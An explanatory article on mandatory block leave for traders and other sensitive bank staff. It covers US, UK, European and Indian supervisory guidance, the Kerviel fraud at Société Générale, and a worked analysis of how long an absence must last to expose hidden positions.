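# Mandatory consecutive leave for traders and other sensitive staff

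## What a mandatory leave rule is

A mandatory leave rule requires staff in sensitive positions to be away from their duties for a set unbroken period each year. Banks apply such rules to traders, clerks who send wire transfers and other employees who could hide a loss or a theft. The period, which bankers call block leave, is usually two weeks or ten working days. A colleague does the absent person's work the whole time. The rule is meant to expose hidden wrongdoing, because someone who has falsified records usually has to keep updating them to keep the wrongdoing hidden, and cannot easily do that from outside the bank.

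The practice is decades old. In the letter *Two-Week Absence Policy* (California DFPI, 1985), the state's Superintendent of Banks explained that no statute required two consecutive weeks away, but that examiners would still list violations of the policy in their reports. Newspapers took up the subject in 2008, after the trader Jérôme Kerviel had hidden enormous positions at the French bank Société Générale.

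### A trader's desk on the first day of leave

Suppose a government bond trader begins her block leave on a Monday. Her book, the set of positions she is responsible for, stays open while she is away. Bond prices move, some of last week's trades have not yet been paid for, and the bank needs to know each evening what the book has made or lost. A colleague from the same desk takes over. He can buy and sell on the book, and at the end of the day he marks it by putting a current price on every position.

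A trader on mandatory leave cannot enter the office or log in to the firm's systems, even from home. FINRA's *Unauthorized Proprietary Trading* (2008), a notice from the body that regulates American brokerage firms, describes a bar on all physical and electronic access to the firm, its facilities and its systems. Practice on email varies. According to Mayer Brown's *Required Absence Guidance Issued by New York Department of Financial Services* (2022), a law firm's summary of that state's revised guidance, a bank may let an absent employee keep using email and instant messages while blocking her access to the accounting systems. But a former Lloyds employee, commenting under Butcher's *Caribbean courtesy of Kerviel?* (2008), an article on a finance jobs site, remembered two weeks with no email at all.

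While the trader is on leave, a stand-in answers her calls. A clerk at another bank calls about a trade that does not match his records, and her own bank's operations staff ask why a payment due last Thursday never came. The trader would normally explain these problems herself, but the stand-in has only the records to go on. She also should not run the book while away by phoning a colleague on the desk. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Required Absences from Sensitive Positions* (1996) advises banks not to let colleagues carry out an absent employee's instructions.

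Both calls are part of the routine that follows every trade. Traders work in the front office, the part of a bank that deals with the market. When a trader agrees to buy bonds, she enters the trade in the bank's system, and the back office does the rest. Its staff first exchange messages with the counterparty (the other side of the trade) to check that both recorded the same price, quantity and date, a step called confirmation. At settlement, often a day or two later, the bank pays for the bonds and receives them. Back-office staff also do reconciliation, which means comparing the bank's records with those of counterparties, exchanges and custodians (the firms that hold securities for the bank) and explaining any differences. Many banks also have a middle office, which measures the risks that traders are taking.

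Suppose a trader has bought £100 million of bonds, far more than her limit allows, and the price has fallen by 3 per cent. To hide the £3 million loss, she enters a fictitious trade, one that no counterparty has agreed to, showing a sale of the same bonds at the price she paid. The purchase and sale cancel out in the bank's records, and the loss disappears. But no one will confirm the sale, and no cash will arrive on the settlement date. Before then she has to cancel the trade and enter another, or invent an explanation for the back office. Concealment is this continuing work of keeping a loss, a position or a theft out of the records that others see. It leaves traces, and FINRA tells firms to look out for repeated cancellations and corrections by one trader, and for trades that fail to confirm or settle on time.

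A trader like this one need not take any money for herself, whereas an embezzler steals money entrusted to him. But embezzlement also takes continual work to stay hidden. A loan officer who has lent to an invented borrower must keep the instalments coming, perhaps out of a second invented loan. A teller who has stolen from a customer's savings needs to be at the window when the customer asks about the balance. The Californian superintendent made much the same argument in 1985, saying that an embezzler has to manipulate records and answer customers' inquiries, so a theft of any size usually requires his constant presence.

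### Sensitive positions

A sensitive position is a job whose holder can execute transactions, move money or alter the records of either, or can cause others to do so. The last part covers people such as the head of a trading desk, who may never enter a trade but can tell a junior what to enter. New York's older letter to banks, which Newsday excerpted, covered staff "capable of influencing or causing such activities to occur" as well as those who deal in transactions or can change official records. It also strongly recommended that banks include every trader.

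Outside the trading room, wire-transfer clerks are the clearest example of sensitive staff, because a single false instruction can send a large sum out of the bank within minutes. A banker whose question appears in BankersOnline's *Why Two Weeks?* also recalled hearing of tellers and proof operators, who check that each day's cheques and deposit slips add up. Loan officers are sensitive staff too, since they can create a debt in the bank's records and release money against it.

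Record-keepers' jobs are sensitive even if they never handle money, because their checks can expose other people's dishonesty. The risk is greatest when one person both handles money and keeps the records. The Federal Reserve asks banks to look most closely at trading and wire-transfer staff who also have reconciliation or other back-office duties, because an employee who can enter a false trade and also answer the query about it needs no accomplice.

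Computer systems have added jobs to the list. According to Mayer Brown, New York's 2022 guidance includes anyone with privileged access to information systems, such as an IT manager who can alter them, and staff who handle specialised products that carry more risk. The Reserve Bank of India's *Mandatory Leave for Employees Posted in Sensitive Positions or Areas of Operation* (2015) gave as examples the treasury, currency chests (vaults of banknotes), risk modelling and model validation. Model validators don't move money, but they are presumably included because a bank relies on its models to estimate how much its positions could lose, and a validator who passes a bad model can hide a danger about as well as a clerk who falsifies a ledger.

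Banks draw up their own lists of the jobs covered. Regulators in both New York and India expect a bank's board, or one of its committees, to decide which jobs to include. California's 1985 policy instead covered every bank employee.

### The forms that forced absence takes

Under **block leave**, the employee takes time off on dates known in advance and returns to the same job. FINRA gives ten consecutive trading days as the typical length. Singapore's regulators chose seven days for trading, risk management and control staff, according to *Singapore urges firms to adopt effective internal controls*, a report on the trade site Risk.net. The days have to be consecutive because a trader could otherwise take twenty Fridays off, the equivalent of four working weeks, without leaving the book for longer than a long weekend.

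California DFPI warned that a bank may lose the entire benefit of mandatory leave if nobody takes over the absent person's duties, because nobody then examines their work. Staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American markets regulator, suggested that firms also use the time for a special review of the trader's portfolio, according to ThinkAdvisor's *SEC Issues Risk Alert on Unauthorized Trading in Brokerage Advisory Accounts* (2012).

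Most rules allow a waiver, a documented exception that lets a person skip or shorten the leave. Someone may have a deal to close, or a small office may have no one else to do the job. An employee with something to hide would give the same reasons, so FINRA treats repeated requests for exemption as a warning sign.

Under **leave ordered without notice**, an employee can't prepare for specific dates because he doesn't know them in advance. In 2015 the Reserve Bank of India called for sensitive staff to take about ten working days of leave in a single spell each year. Banks were also to order holders of certain highly sensitive posts away from their desks for a set number of days without warning. Directions from the Reserve Bank of India (2025) drop this distinction and require banks to send everyone in a sensitive position on unannounced leave each year, for at least ten working days in one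 spell. Employees still know that the order will come at some point in the year, so the surprise is only partial.

**Job rotation** moves staff between posts, so that a successor takes over each person's work until the next move. A successor who will be responsible for a trading book for the next year has more reason to question each position in it than someone covering for two weeks. But the previous holder still works at the bank, and may still have his old passwords if nobody has cancelled them. The Federal Reserve accepts rotation in place of leave, or a mixture of the two, and mentions continuous rotation as a possibility for smaller institutions. Indian banks must have both a rotation policy and mandatory leave.

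A **desk holiday** is a period in which a trader stays at work but a colleague runs and values the trader's positions. People have used the phrase loosely. Finextra, reporting the advice that Britain's Financial Services Authority gave banks in 2008, described a break from marking or valuing one's own book while a colleague takes over. In Butcher's account of the same advice, traders switch to colleagues' books. The Committee of European Banking Supervisors (CEBS) used the term more strictly. When respondents to its consultation worried that two weeks' compulsory leave might conflict with national laws, CEBS replied in its *Feedback statement on the consultation paper on the management of operational risks* (2010) that a desk holiday could achieve the same thing if it kept the employee out of the front-office computer systems.

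If a trader hands over only the valuation of her positions, she can still enter and cancel trades, so she can keep replacing one fictitious trade with another. The colleague doing the valuation might notice a position that makes no sense, but the trader can continue the concealment. Locking her out of the systems prevents her from entering or cancelling trades herself, but she is still in the office and can offer her colleague an explanation for anything that looks wrong.

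### Holiday entitlement and garden leave

Annual holiday, unlike block leave, exists for the worker's benefit. The worker usually has some say over the dates and can often take odd days. A bank may still count block leave against annual holiday, and the two can feel identical to the employee. Compulsory holiday can also be for the worker's benefit. Quartz's *Goldman Sachs is insisting its staff take more vacation* describes a requirement that all staff take at least 15 days a year, including at least one unbroken week. The hope was that they would come back refreshed, which can happen even if nobody opens their files while they are away.

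Block leave serves the bank, and its purpose can be entirely separate from the worker's interest. In the Californian letter of 1985, for example, the superintendent offered no opinion on when an employee's right to the two weeks might "vest", or legally become the employee's own, because the policy concerned the safety of the bank.

Garden leave follows resignation, or sometimes dismissal. The employee stays on the payroll through the notice period but must keep away from work, so that he cannot take fresh information or clients to his next employer. As on the first day of block leave, his pass stops working and a colleague takes over his book. This may expose something he has hidden, but garden leave comes only once, at the end of the job, when a hidden loss may be years old, and an employee who resigns chooses the timing himself. Unlike suspension, which follows an accusation, block leave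 applies to everyone in a sensitive position and implies no suspicion.

### The disagreement over the rule

The Federal Reserve counts mandatory absence among the "basic tenets" of internal control, and supervisors elsewhere have taken a similar view. But banks don't always enforce it. Gareth Hughes, then head of human resources at Royal Bank of Canada in London, told Butcher that every bank he had worked for had something like a two-week rule, but that it was "a question of how well it's enforced". The Independent reported in the same year that some banks were not following the rule. Others doubt that the rule exposes much wrongdoing, or enough to justify the disruption. Small banks told New York's regulator that they had so few staff that it was impractical to spare one for two consecutive weeks.

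## Why two weeks away should expose a hidden position

Block leave is meant to interrupt the upkeep a hidden position needs. Jérôme Kerviel's fraud at Société Générale shows how much work that upkeep can take. *Mission Green* (2008), a report by the bank's own inspectors, counted 947 fictitious trades that he had used to mask his positions, more than one for every working day between July 2005, when the earliest appeared, and January 2008. He cancelled them before anyone could confirm or settle them, and replaced them with new ones. Another 115 false transactions involved matched purchases and sales at different prices, which let him hide profits he could not have explained. On 1 March 2007, for example, he recorded buying 2,266,500 SolarWorld shares at €63 and selling the same number at €53, an invented loss of €22.7 million.

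Kerviel also had to answer questions from control staff. When they asked about an odd trade, he often cancelled or changed it, which left them with nothing to resolve. Seven times he used a forged email to support his account. The inspectors thought that managing the false trades had probably added a lot of work to his legitimate job.

### A hidden loss of £40 million

In this invented example, a trader at a London bank is allowed to hold only small positions in share-index futures, which are exchange-traded contracts to buy or sell an index at a set price on a later date. He has secretly bought £800 million of them. The index has since fallen by 5 per cent, so he has lost £40 million. The exchange's clearing house, which stands between buyers and sellers, collects losses in cash every day through margin calls. The bank has paid, and the trader has told its cash desk that the money will soon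 come back.

To hide the loss, he enters a fictitious forward, a private contract much like a future, in the bank's records. It shows that he sold £800 million of the same index to a small broker before the fall, for a profit so far of £40 million. The forward also gains whenever the futures lose, so the value of the book barely moves from day to day. It starts thirteen working days after he enters it, and the back office asks counterparties to confirm such contracts five working days before they start, so he has eight working days before anyone contacts the broker. Each time the eight days are nearly up, he cancels the forward and enters another with later dates.

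He must now take ten working days of block leave. On the Friday evening before it begins, he enters a new forward, and the bank then cuts off his access.

On Monday and Tuesday nothing happens. The stand-in prices the positions, and the futures and the forward cancel out.

On Wednesday, day three, the index falls by about 1 per cent and the futures lose another £8 million, which the clearing house requires in cash. The forward shows a matching gain but brings in no cash. The cash desk asks the stand-in why a book that hardly changes in value needs £8 million. He doesn't know, but he supposes the broker will pay when the forward settles, and he makes a note to ask the trader.

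The rest of the week is quiet. On the second Monday, day six, the finance department asks him to explain the book's gains and losses for the month. He finds a gain of £48 million on a single forward with a broker the desk rarely uses. A broker that owed the bank so much would normally have handed over collateral, but this one has handed over none. He also can't find any message in which the trader agreed the deal. He tells the head of the desk, who decides to wait for the broker's confirmation.

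On Wednesday, day eight, the back office asks the broker to confirm the forward. The broker replies on Thursday that it has no such trade. The trader would have called this a typing error, cancelled the forward and entered another with a different firm. The stand-in cannot explain the discrepancy, and he has already raised two other oddities about the same contract. That afternoon, with one day of the trader's leave remaining, the risk department removes the forward from the records, which leaves a loss of £48 million and an enormous position with nothing to offset it.

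If the bank had required only five days of leave, the trader would have come back on the second Monday, before the back office wrote to the broker. He would have found one awkward note about a margin call, explained it away, and replaced the forward on the Tuesday. Splitting ten days of leave into two separate five-day absences would fail in the same way.

Some clues in the example are more reliable than others. At Société Générale, the back office paid each clearing house one sum a day for all the bank's margin calls, and nobody had the job of tracking the amounts by account. At a bank that works this way, nobody might ever raise the Wednesday query about £8 million. The broker's denial is harder to avoid because it comes from outside the bank and contradicts the bank's records.

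### How long the absence has to last

The absence must outlast the longest gap between the trader's necessary interventions, plus the time a discrepancy takes to reach someone who will act on it. Call the gap G, the delay R and the length of the leave L, all in working days. The leave exposes the concealment if

L ≥ G + R.

In the example, G is eight and R is one, so nine days would have been just enough. Ten days would have left one to spare, and five would have been too few.

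The Federal Reserve asks that the absence be long enough for all pending transactions to clear, which covers most of G, but R can be just as important. At Société Générale, a risk report picked up eight of Kerviel's false forwards on Monday 7 January 2008. Staff in several departments exchanged emails, asked him for explanations and met with him. On Saturday 19 January, a call to the supposed counterparty finally revealed that the trade did not exist. By then ten working days had passed, the length of an entire block leave.

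Kerviel was at work throughout and kept supplying new answers, so his absence would presumably have shortened the delay. But it might not have reduced it to a day, because a discrepancy can reach several people before it reaches one who will act. The inspectors counted 39 alerts directly linked to the fraud. In most cases staff had followed their procedures correctly but didn't check whether what he told them was true or report the matter to their superiors.

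G depends on which checks the trader has to get past, and he may be able to choose slow ones. Kerviel used trades with a deferred start, which the back office confirmed only about five days before the start date. He also recorded trades with one of the bank's own subsidiaries. These trades needed no confirmation, and accountants reconciled them once a month. For short periods he used manual adjustments to the value of his book, knowing that staff checked these only at the end of the month.

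If a bank checks for false entries only at month end, a trader can take two weeks off mid-month and return in time to remove his. The bank can respond by choosing leave dates that include the month end, or by running the monthly checks early while he is away. It can also keep the timetable of checks secret from traders. FINRA advises firms to limit who knows how they divide up trade monitoring, because a trader who knows that different staff review different products can spread his fictitious trades across those products.

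### What next-day settlement changes

A shorter interval between trade and settlement gives a fictitious trade less time before it fails, and so reduces G.

The United States, Canada, Mexico and Argentina moved to settlement on the next business day in May 2024, according to *About T+1 settlement*, from Britain's Financial Conduct Authority. Britain and the European Union, which now allow two business days, are due to follow on 11 October 2027, and Switzerland in the same month. The EU's date is already law under *Regulation (EU) 2025/2075 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025). Britain's was still a plan in October 2026, as EconoTimes' *UK Plans Oct. 11, 2027, T+1 Start as Securities Lenders Address Gaps* (2026) reported, and the government had yet to put the final rules before Parliament.

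Confirmation is also getting faster. A&O Shearman's *EC adopts Delegated Regulations on amending RTS under CSDR* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes EU rules that tighten the confirmation process and set earlier deadlines for the information needed to settle a trade. Société Générale's *Regulatory T+1 Takes Effect in Europe in December 2026* (2026) gave 7 December 2026 as the date for the confirmation stage. That date may matter more for a hidden position than the settlement date, because a false trade usually fails at confirmation, before it reaches settlement.

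With next-day settlement, a trader has to replace an ordinary fictitious share trade every day. If the back office takes a day to get a query to the right person, an absence of two or three days should expose the trader.

Even with faster settlement, banks could not safely shorten block leave to three days, because a trader can hide losses in kinds of trade that the change does not cover. The EU regulation exempts privately negotiated trades, even those executed on an exchange, along with many securities loans and repurchase deals. In Britain, according to the UK government's *Policy note* (2025), the industry taskforce behind the change thinks the requirement will generally not cover derivatives, which are contracts whose value depends on some other asset. The forward in the invented example is a derivative, so it would still last eight days. Roughly two-thirds of Kerviel's 947 fictitious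 trades were index futures for which he gave no counterparty or only a placeholder, and faster settlement of shares would not have affected them.

### How long a fraud can last

Leave that comes once a year can leave a fraud in place for a long time, even if it works fairly well. Suppose that a fraud starts on a random date, that leave comes every twelve months, and that each leave exposes the fraud with probability p. The first leave comes, on average, half a year after the start. The average number of leaves needed to expose the fraud is 1/p, and each one after the first adds a year. The mean time to exposure, in years, is therefore

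1/2 + (1/p − 1) = 1/p − 1/2.

If leave always exposes the fraud, the average fraud lasts six months. If p is one half, it lasts eighteen months, and if p is one quarter, it lasts three and a half years. Two block leaves a year would halve these times if both were long enough.

The real delay may be longer. Someone who starts a fraud just after returning from leave has a full year before the next leave, which raises the mean delay to 1/p years, or two years when p is one half. Rules that require one absence per calendar year also allow uneven gaps. A trader who takes leave in early January of one year and late December of the next works for almost two years in between.

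The formula assumes that every leave has the same independent chance, p, of exposing a fraud, which may be wrong. Suppose half of all hidden frauds face only month-end checks, and the people behind them always take leave mid-month. Suppose also that leave exposes none of these frauds but all of the others. A bank that looked at a single year would estimate p as one half and expect a mean time to detection of eighteen months. In fact, half the frauds would end at the first leave, and leave would never expose the rest.

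Losses can also grow too quickly for an annual check to catch them in time. Kerviel built up his last position, of €49 billion, between 2 and 18 January 2008.

### Deterrence, and leave without notice

A leave rule may deter fraud as well as detect it. People who know they will have to hand over their work may decide not to start hiding anything, or may own up sooner. Deterrence is hard to observe because a bank with no fraud looks the same as a bank that has missed all its fraud: neither will have discovered any.

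A clerk planning to steal a little every month for years has good reason to consider how many leaves she will have to take. If each leave has a probability p of exposing her, her chance of getting through n of them is (1 − p) to the power n. When p is one half, she has a one in eight chance of getting through three. But a trader who hides a loss on Tuesday may expect to win the money back by Friday, and he will hardly think about the leave he has booked for August. In both cases the deterrent depends on what the person believes p to be, and a trader who knows the back office well may believe it is close to zero.

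A trader who knows the dates of his leave can also prepare for it, perhaps by closing the position. In the invented example, selling all the futures before he goes would stop the margin calls, but he would still need the false forward to hide the missing £40 million. Kerviel had a similar problem with a profit. He had closed his hidden index positions by 31 December 2007, but he needed false forwards to conceal the roughly €1.5 billion he had made on them that year. Those eight false trades set off the alerts in January. Closing a position beforehand works best for someone whose gains or losses are small enough to pass as ordinary business.

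A trader who knows his leave dates in advance can hide a loss behind a false trade that will last until he returns. Suppose he enters a false forward that starts in 25 working days. The back office will not ask for confirmation for twenty days, so he can take his ten days of leave and return with ten days to spare. A failed confirmation will not expose him while he is away.

If the bank sends the trader away without warning on a random day in the forward's twenty-day life, the confirmation may fall due while he is gone. The query then needs one more day to reach someone who will act, so the confirmation must fall due in the first nine days of his absence for the leave to expose the position. The chance of that is nine in twenty, or 45 per cent. With one such leave a year, the mean time to exposure is about 21 months.

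The trader could reduce the risk by replacing the forward every evening, so that he always had nearly twenty days left. But he would then make about twenty times as many cancellations, and FINRA lists repeated cancellations by one trader as a warning sign. Some of the firms FINRA consulted let only middle- or back-office staff enter cancellations.

Job rotation can also come as a surprise. *Internal Routine and Controls* (2004), a chapter of the examination manual of the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which insures American bank deposits, calls for rotation that is "planned and unannounced". But without notice, the absent employee has no time to hand over properly, so the stand-in will meet more puzzles with innocent explanations and may find it harder to pick out the one that matters.

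### What the argument assumes

The bank has to cut off the trader's access completely. Replacing a false trade takes a few minutes, and in the £40 million example a single login on day seven would have kept the position hidden for another eight working days. Blocking his own account may not be enough, because he could still log in remotely with a colleague's password. FINRA noted that some rogue traders had been able to falsify records because of lapses in password security.

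The stand-in has to understand the book and be willing to question it. When a Société Générale employee asked Kerviel about the eight forwards, she received an explanation she later admitted she had not understood, and the bank treated the matter as closed two days later. A junior trader covering for the most profitable person on the desk might assume any confusion was his own fault.

Leave can expose a hidden position only if there is a second record that the trader doesn't control, such as a clearing house's statement or a counterparty's list of trades. Some positions have no such record. If a bond rarely trades, the only available price may be the trader's estimate, and a stand-in who carries last week's figure forward will find nothing that contradicts it. The stand-in would have to value the bond again, and even then the two could disagree in good faith.

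The argument also depends on the trader having no accomplice. Société Générale's inspectors found indications that an assistant in the middle office had colluded with Kerviel. The assistant had entered almost 15 per cent of the fictitious trades, and other departments went to him with questions about Kerviel's trading. The inspectors could not question him because a criminal investigation was under way, and they left the courts to decide whether he had been complicit. An accomplice in such a post could replace false trades and answer queries throughout the trader's absence.

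Mandatory leave does little to expose misconduct that takes no continuing work to hide. A clerk who sends one large payment to an account abroad has nothing to maintain afterwards, and neither does an employee who copies a customer list or tips off a friend about a takeover. A loan officer who takes a bribe to approve a loan has nothing to hide in the accounts as long as the borrower keeps paying. Theft from a customer normally does need continuing concealment, but the owner of a dormant account may go years without asking about the money. The American manual lists dormant accounts among the things that two employees should control jointly.

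## What bank supervisors ask for in the United States, Britain and elsewhere

Most bank supervisors who favour block leave recommend it but have not made it law. In the United States, supervisors tell banks in letters and manuals that they expect two weeks' leave, but no federal statute requires it. British supervisors recommended two weeks in 2008. European supervisors agreed guidelines in 2010 that let employees stay at work if they cannot use the trading systems. India, by contrast, requires banks to put sensitive staff on leave every year without warning.

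### Embezzlement before rogue trading

American supervisors first wanted two weeks' consecutive leave as a way to catch embezzlers, and their older texts do not mention traders. California was already applying its policy to every bank employee in 1985. There was no statute on leave, but the superintendent considered it "a matter of safe and sound banking practice". American supervisors can act against unsafe or unsound practices even where no specific rule forbids them, so the California DFPI could warn that a breach might lead to regulatory action. It also told examiners to raise any breach with the bank's senior management.

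The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) took the same position for the banks it examines. According to Zavoina's *Vacations* (2021), an article for the Oklahoma Bankers Association, the FDIC wrote to banks in 1995 endorsing an uninterrupted absence of at least two weeks for active officers and employees. The 2004 edition of its examination manual repeats the Californian argument about embezzlers almost word for word. The manual's chapter on internal controls, *Internal Routine and Controls*, has only one paragraph on leave, which applies the two weeks to officers and employees in general and lists no sensitive jobs. This broad coverage makes sense if the worry is theft, because nearly everyone at a small branch handles cash, cheques or customers' accounts, while only a few people at a bank can trade.

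Under the manual, if a bank fell short, examiners were to encourage its board of directors to review and approve each year the policy the bank actually followed and the exceptions it allowed. The bank also needed other controls to make up for the shorter absence. If the examiner still thought the policy deficient, he or she was to discuss it with the chief executive and the board.

Zavoina describes a later edition, from March 2015, which kept the recommendation of two consecutive weeks. Examiners were to discuss any significant deficiencies in their report and consider them when rating the bank's management, one of several ratings that American supervisors give every bank. A deficiency could lie in the leave policy or in the controls that compensate for it, so a bank with short leave and strong controls was unlikely to be marked down. Zavoina believed examiners would ask such a bank about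 its policy and do little else.

In 1995, a trader at the New York office of Daiwa, a Japanese bank that the New York State Banking Department regulated, admitted to $1.1 billion of hidden losses. According to Arndorfer's *Spare change*, a column in the trade paper American Banker, the state's banking superintendent, Neil Levin, responded in August 1996 with a letter urging banks to make key staff take two weeks off a year.

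Levin kept the older reasoning but widened it. California and the FDIC had written about embezzlement, whereas the passages that Newsday reprinted from New York's letter concern any "fraud or illegal scheme" of substantial size. The letter also added correspondent banks, which handle payments and accounts for other banks, to the list of people whose questions a wrongdoer must be there to answer. New York required the employee to be "off-site and off-line", with no way of doing the bank's business through a computer link. Neither the Californian letter nor the FDIC's paragraph on leave had mentioned computers.

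New York wanted banks to record exceptions in writing and not to grant them repeatedly to the same person. Examiners would review each bank's policy during their regular inspections.

Employees could receive the requirement in such a letter as an unexplained order. One bank worker wrote to Newsday's advice column after her employer changed its charter, the licence that determines which authority supervises a bank. Management had announced that everyone must now take two weeks together each year, and offered an extra week to those who did not have enough holiday. She was happy with the extra time but wanted to split it up. Her bank had gone further than New York asked, since the letter concerned only sensitive positions. A bank may find it simpler to require everyone to take the leave than to tell some staff that their jobs are sensitive.

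### The Federal Reserve's letter, clause by clause

The Federal Reserve followed New York in December 1996 with a letter, SR 96-37, to the heads of supervision at the regional Reserve Banks. They were to pass the guidance on to every domestic and foreign banking organisation they supervised. The guidance is less than two pages long and remains the fullest American statement of what block leave should involve.

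The Federal Reserve asked banks to start by assessing where they were most at risk. They were to consider all employees, but only those in sensitive positions had to take the leave. This was less than California or the FDIC had asked for, as both had wanted nearly all employees to take it.

The Federal Reserve says sensitive staff should be away for at least two consecutive weeks. The absence should also last long enough, "under all circumstances", for all pending transactions to clear and for someone independent to monitor the transactions that the absent employee normally starts or processes. Taken literally, the clause about pending transactions could require much more than two weeks. A trader who hid a loss behind a forward starting in 25 working days would have to stay away for five weeks. A bank with a large derivatives business always has contracts waiting to start or settle, and the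 Federal Reserve does not explain which of them count as pending.

Another employee must process the absent person's daily work, which the Federal Reserve calls "of primary importance". The bank must also block the absentee's remote access to its systems, and should not let colleagues carry out the absentee's instructions. The rule on instructions is much harder to enforce, because a bank can block an account with one change to a computer system but can't easily know whether a junior has taken a call from an absent boss on a private phone.

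Managers may grant exceptions, but they have to document each one and tell internal audit, the department that tests the bank's own controls, who received it and why. This makes it harder for the head of a trading desk to excuse his most profitable trader year after year without anyone outside the desk noticing. Unlike New York four months earlier, the Federal Reserve set no limit on repeated exceptions.

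Institutions can rotate staff between duties instead of requiring leave. The Federal Reserve suggests this particularly to smaller institutions, so that a leave requirement does not overburden them or their staff.

The letter's last clauses deal with enforcement. A bank whose procedures lack these practices should amend them promptly, circulate them to all employees and keep proof that each employee has received them. Auditors should include the leave policy in their regular work and look for ways around it, including electronic access. The audit requirement is the part of the letter most likely to catch a bank that has a good rule but ignores it. An auditor can compare the leave register with the trading system's user log and see within an hour whether anyone entered trades while on leave.

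The Federal Reserve revised the guidance on 1 October 2025 to remove references to reputational risk. The opening sentence now gives the purposes of internal control as safeguarding the bank's assets and capital and avoiding undue legal risk. The Federal Reserve kept the expectation of two consecutive weeks of leave and the rest of the procedure. Such a narrow revision is little evidence that officials reconsidered the case for leave, but it does show that the letter is still current policy.

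### How much force the guidance has

The Federal Reserve's letter, SR 96-37, is not legally binding, so examiners can't penalise a bank for breaking it. But Mayer Brown points out that examiners often use such guidance when they apply binding requirements, such as the federal guidelines on safety and soundness. For example, an examiner who finds that a wire-transfer clerk has not been away for more than three days in four years can treat this as a sign that the bank's internal controls fall below the binding standard. The bank then has to show that other controls make up for the missed leave.

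Examiners seem to vary in how hard they press banks on mandatory leave. In one of its manuals, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises banks with a national charter, asks its examiners whether a bank has periodic unannounced rotation of duties or leave that ensures at least two weeks' absence. Zavoina, who worked at a national bank for more than twenty years, recalled that mandatory leave was never an issue in its examinations. He had read that examiners pay more attention to it at larger national banks.

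Oklahoma does have a binding rule, but it requires only half as much leave. The state's administrative code requires each bank officer and employee, once eligible for vacation, to be absent for at least five consecutive banking days every calendar year while others do their work. To excuse anyone, a bank needs written approval from its bonding company, which insures it against employee dishonesty. This is a sensible check, because the insurer may have to pay if an excused employee steals. The board must then approve each person individually and record the decision in its minutes.

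Zavoina advises Oklahoma's banks that an employee has to be absent but doesn't have to be on holiday. A finance chief who spends Monday to Friday at a conference, including travel, has met the requirement as long as she does none of her usual work and advises nobody on it. If a winter storm shuts the bank for two of someone's five days and no transactions go through, the bank should consider extending the absence. Staff who donate unused leave to a sick colleague should normally keep five days for themselves. If a colleague is told not to worry about an account that fails to balance because the absentee will sort it out on her return, that defeats the purpose of the leave.

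He also gives his own waiver as an example of a reasonable one. His bank commonly excused him because he was its entire compliance department and would have been hard to replace. He handled no cash, made no loans and kept no ledgers, so his absence was unlikely to reveal anything.

Zavoina thinks five days is often long enough for a hidden theft to come to light. That may be right for a teller, whose cash somebody counts, or for a clerk whose accounts have to balance. It is less convincing for a trader, who can choose contracts that nobody will try to confirm for a week or more, but Oklahoma's code doesn't distinguish between these jobs.

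New York no longer sets a fixed length of leave. In January 2022 the Department of Financial Services, the successor to the State Banking Department, asked for views on the 1996 letter and received 72 comments. Small banks said it was difficult to cover for absent staff, and several respondents argued that newer technology had made employees easier to monitor. The department replaced the letter that November.

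Each bank under its supervision must now write its own policy that identifies the sensitive positions, defines absence, sets the number of days, and explains how the bank will guard against fraud by people who no longer take the full two weeks. The board approves the procedures, including those for waivers, and the bank periodically checks that the policy works. A bank may keep the old two-week rule if it has evaluated its internal controls, documented the evaluation, and found the controls consistent with the 1996 letter.

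The department's old letter "strongly recommend[ed]" two weeks, though Mayer Brown describes it as having required them. New York has therefore moved from recommending a specific length to expecting a policy that each bank can defend. A bank that sets five days for its payments clerks now has to explain why five is enough, rather than why it departed from the recommended two weeks.

Many New York banks may not be able to use this freedom. Some also answer to the Federal Reserve, whose letter still includes the two-week period, and Mayer Brown advised those banks to consult their federal supervisors before adopting a shorter one.

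### Brokerage firms

American brokerage firms took up mandatory leave later than banks. In early 2008, with several cases of unauthorised trading in the news, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) asked a range of firms about their controls. That April, it published practices for firms to consider. It reported that an increasing number of firms had identified sensitive jobs and required the people in them to stay away, typically for ten consecutive trading days. A rule of two calendar weeks would be slightly weaker, because two weeks around Christmas may include only seven or eight trading days.

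FINRA urged firms to consider a mandatory leave policy but accepted that it might not be feasible or reasonable for all of them. It also did not promise that firms that followed the notice would be safe from regulatory action. However, firms that also belonged to the New York Stock Exchange had to review their own trading in listed securities and investigate trades that might break the law. Mandatory leave could help them do this.

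FINRA was firmer about enforcement. It told firms to grant exemptions only in unusual circumstances and to monitor more closely anyone who kept asking for them. It had in mind a recent case in which the firm had a leave policy, but the trader had not taken the full leave for several years. It also told firms to make sure their computer systems could block access by someone on leave, which is worth testing before the first trader goes.

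FINRA proposed that firms that decide against mandatory leave find a way to identify traders who have taken no extended leave in the past year and review their activity. This takes little work, since the personnel department already has the leave records and nobody has to cover a desk. But the trader is at work during the review and can keep up any concealment, so the firm loses the main advantage of mandatory leave. The review is probably most useful for deciding whom to send on leave first.

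### Britain after Société Générale

After Société Générale announced its losses on 24 January 2008, supervisors at Britain's Financial Services Authority (FSA) spoke informally to about 50 of the largest trading banks in London. In March the FSA published advice in *Market Watch 25*, an issue of its newsletter on financial markets. The advice consisted of 17 questions and recommendations, according to *FSA releases systems and controls questions on SG rogue trading incident*, a report on Risk.net.

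The FSA covered two-week holidays under the heading of front-office culture, asking in its press release whether traders are encouraged to take two weeks' continuous holiday. Finextra's *FSA warns on rogue trader risks* reported the advice as saying that banks should encourage or require it. Encouraging leave is a very different policy from requiring it. An honest trader who is tired may respond to encouragement, but a trader with a hidden position will decline.

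The FSA also suggested desk holidays. Finextra described them as an addition to the two weeks of leave, while Butcher's article for eFinancialCareers (2008) described them as an alternative for traders unwilling to leave the office during market turmoil. Adding a desk holiday lets the bank check the trader's book a second time during the year. Using one to replace the leave is a much weaker control, because the trader can still enter and cancel trades.

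None of this was binding. The newsletter listed measures for firms to consider when they reviewed their controls, and the FSA stressed that it was not commenting on events at Société Générale. The French government's response was even milder on leave. After an inquiry into the affair, Finextra reported, the government called on banks to watch for unusual behaviour, such as a trader taking no holidays, which they could do without requiring anyone to take leave.

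The recommendation was also not new to London. Butcher wrote that most traders in the City, London's financial district, already had to take ten days off, particularly at American banks. The head of credit trading at one firm told her it had been "standard practice for ages". Her evidence comes from a few insiders, not a survey, but it is consistent with the Federal Reserve's guidance, which had gone to foreign and domestic banking organisations more than eleven years earlier.

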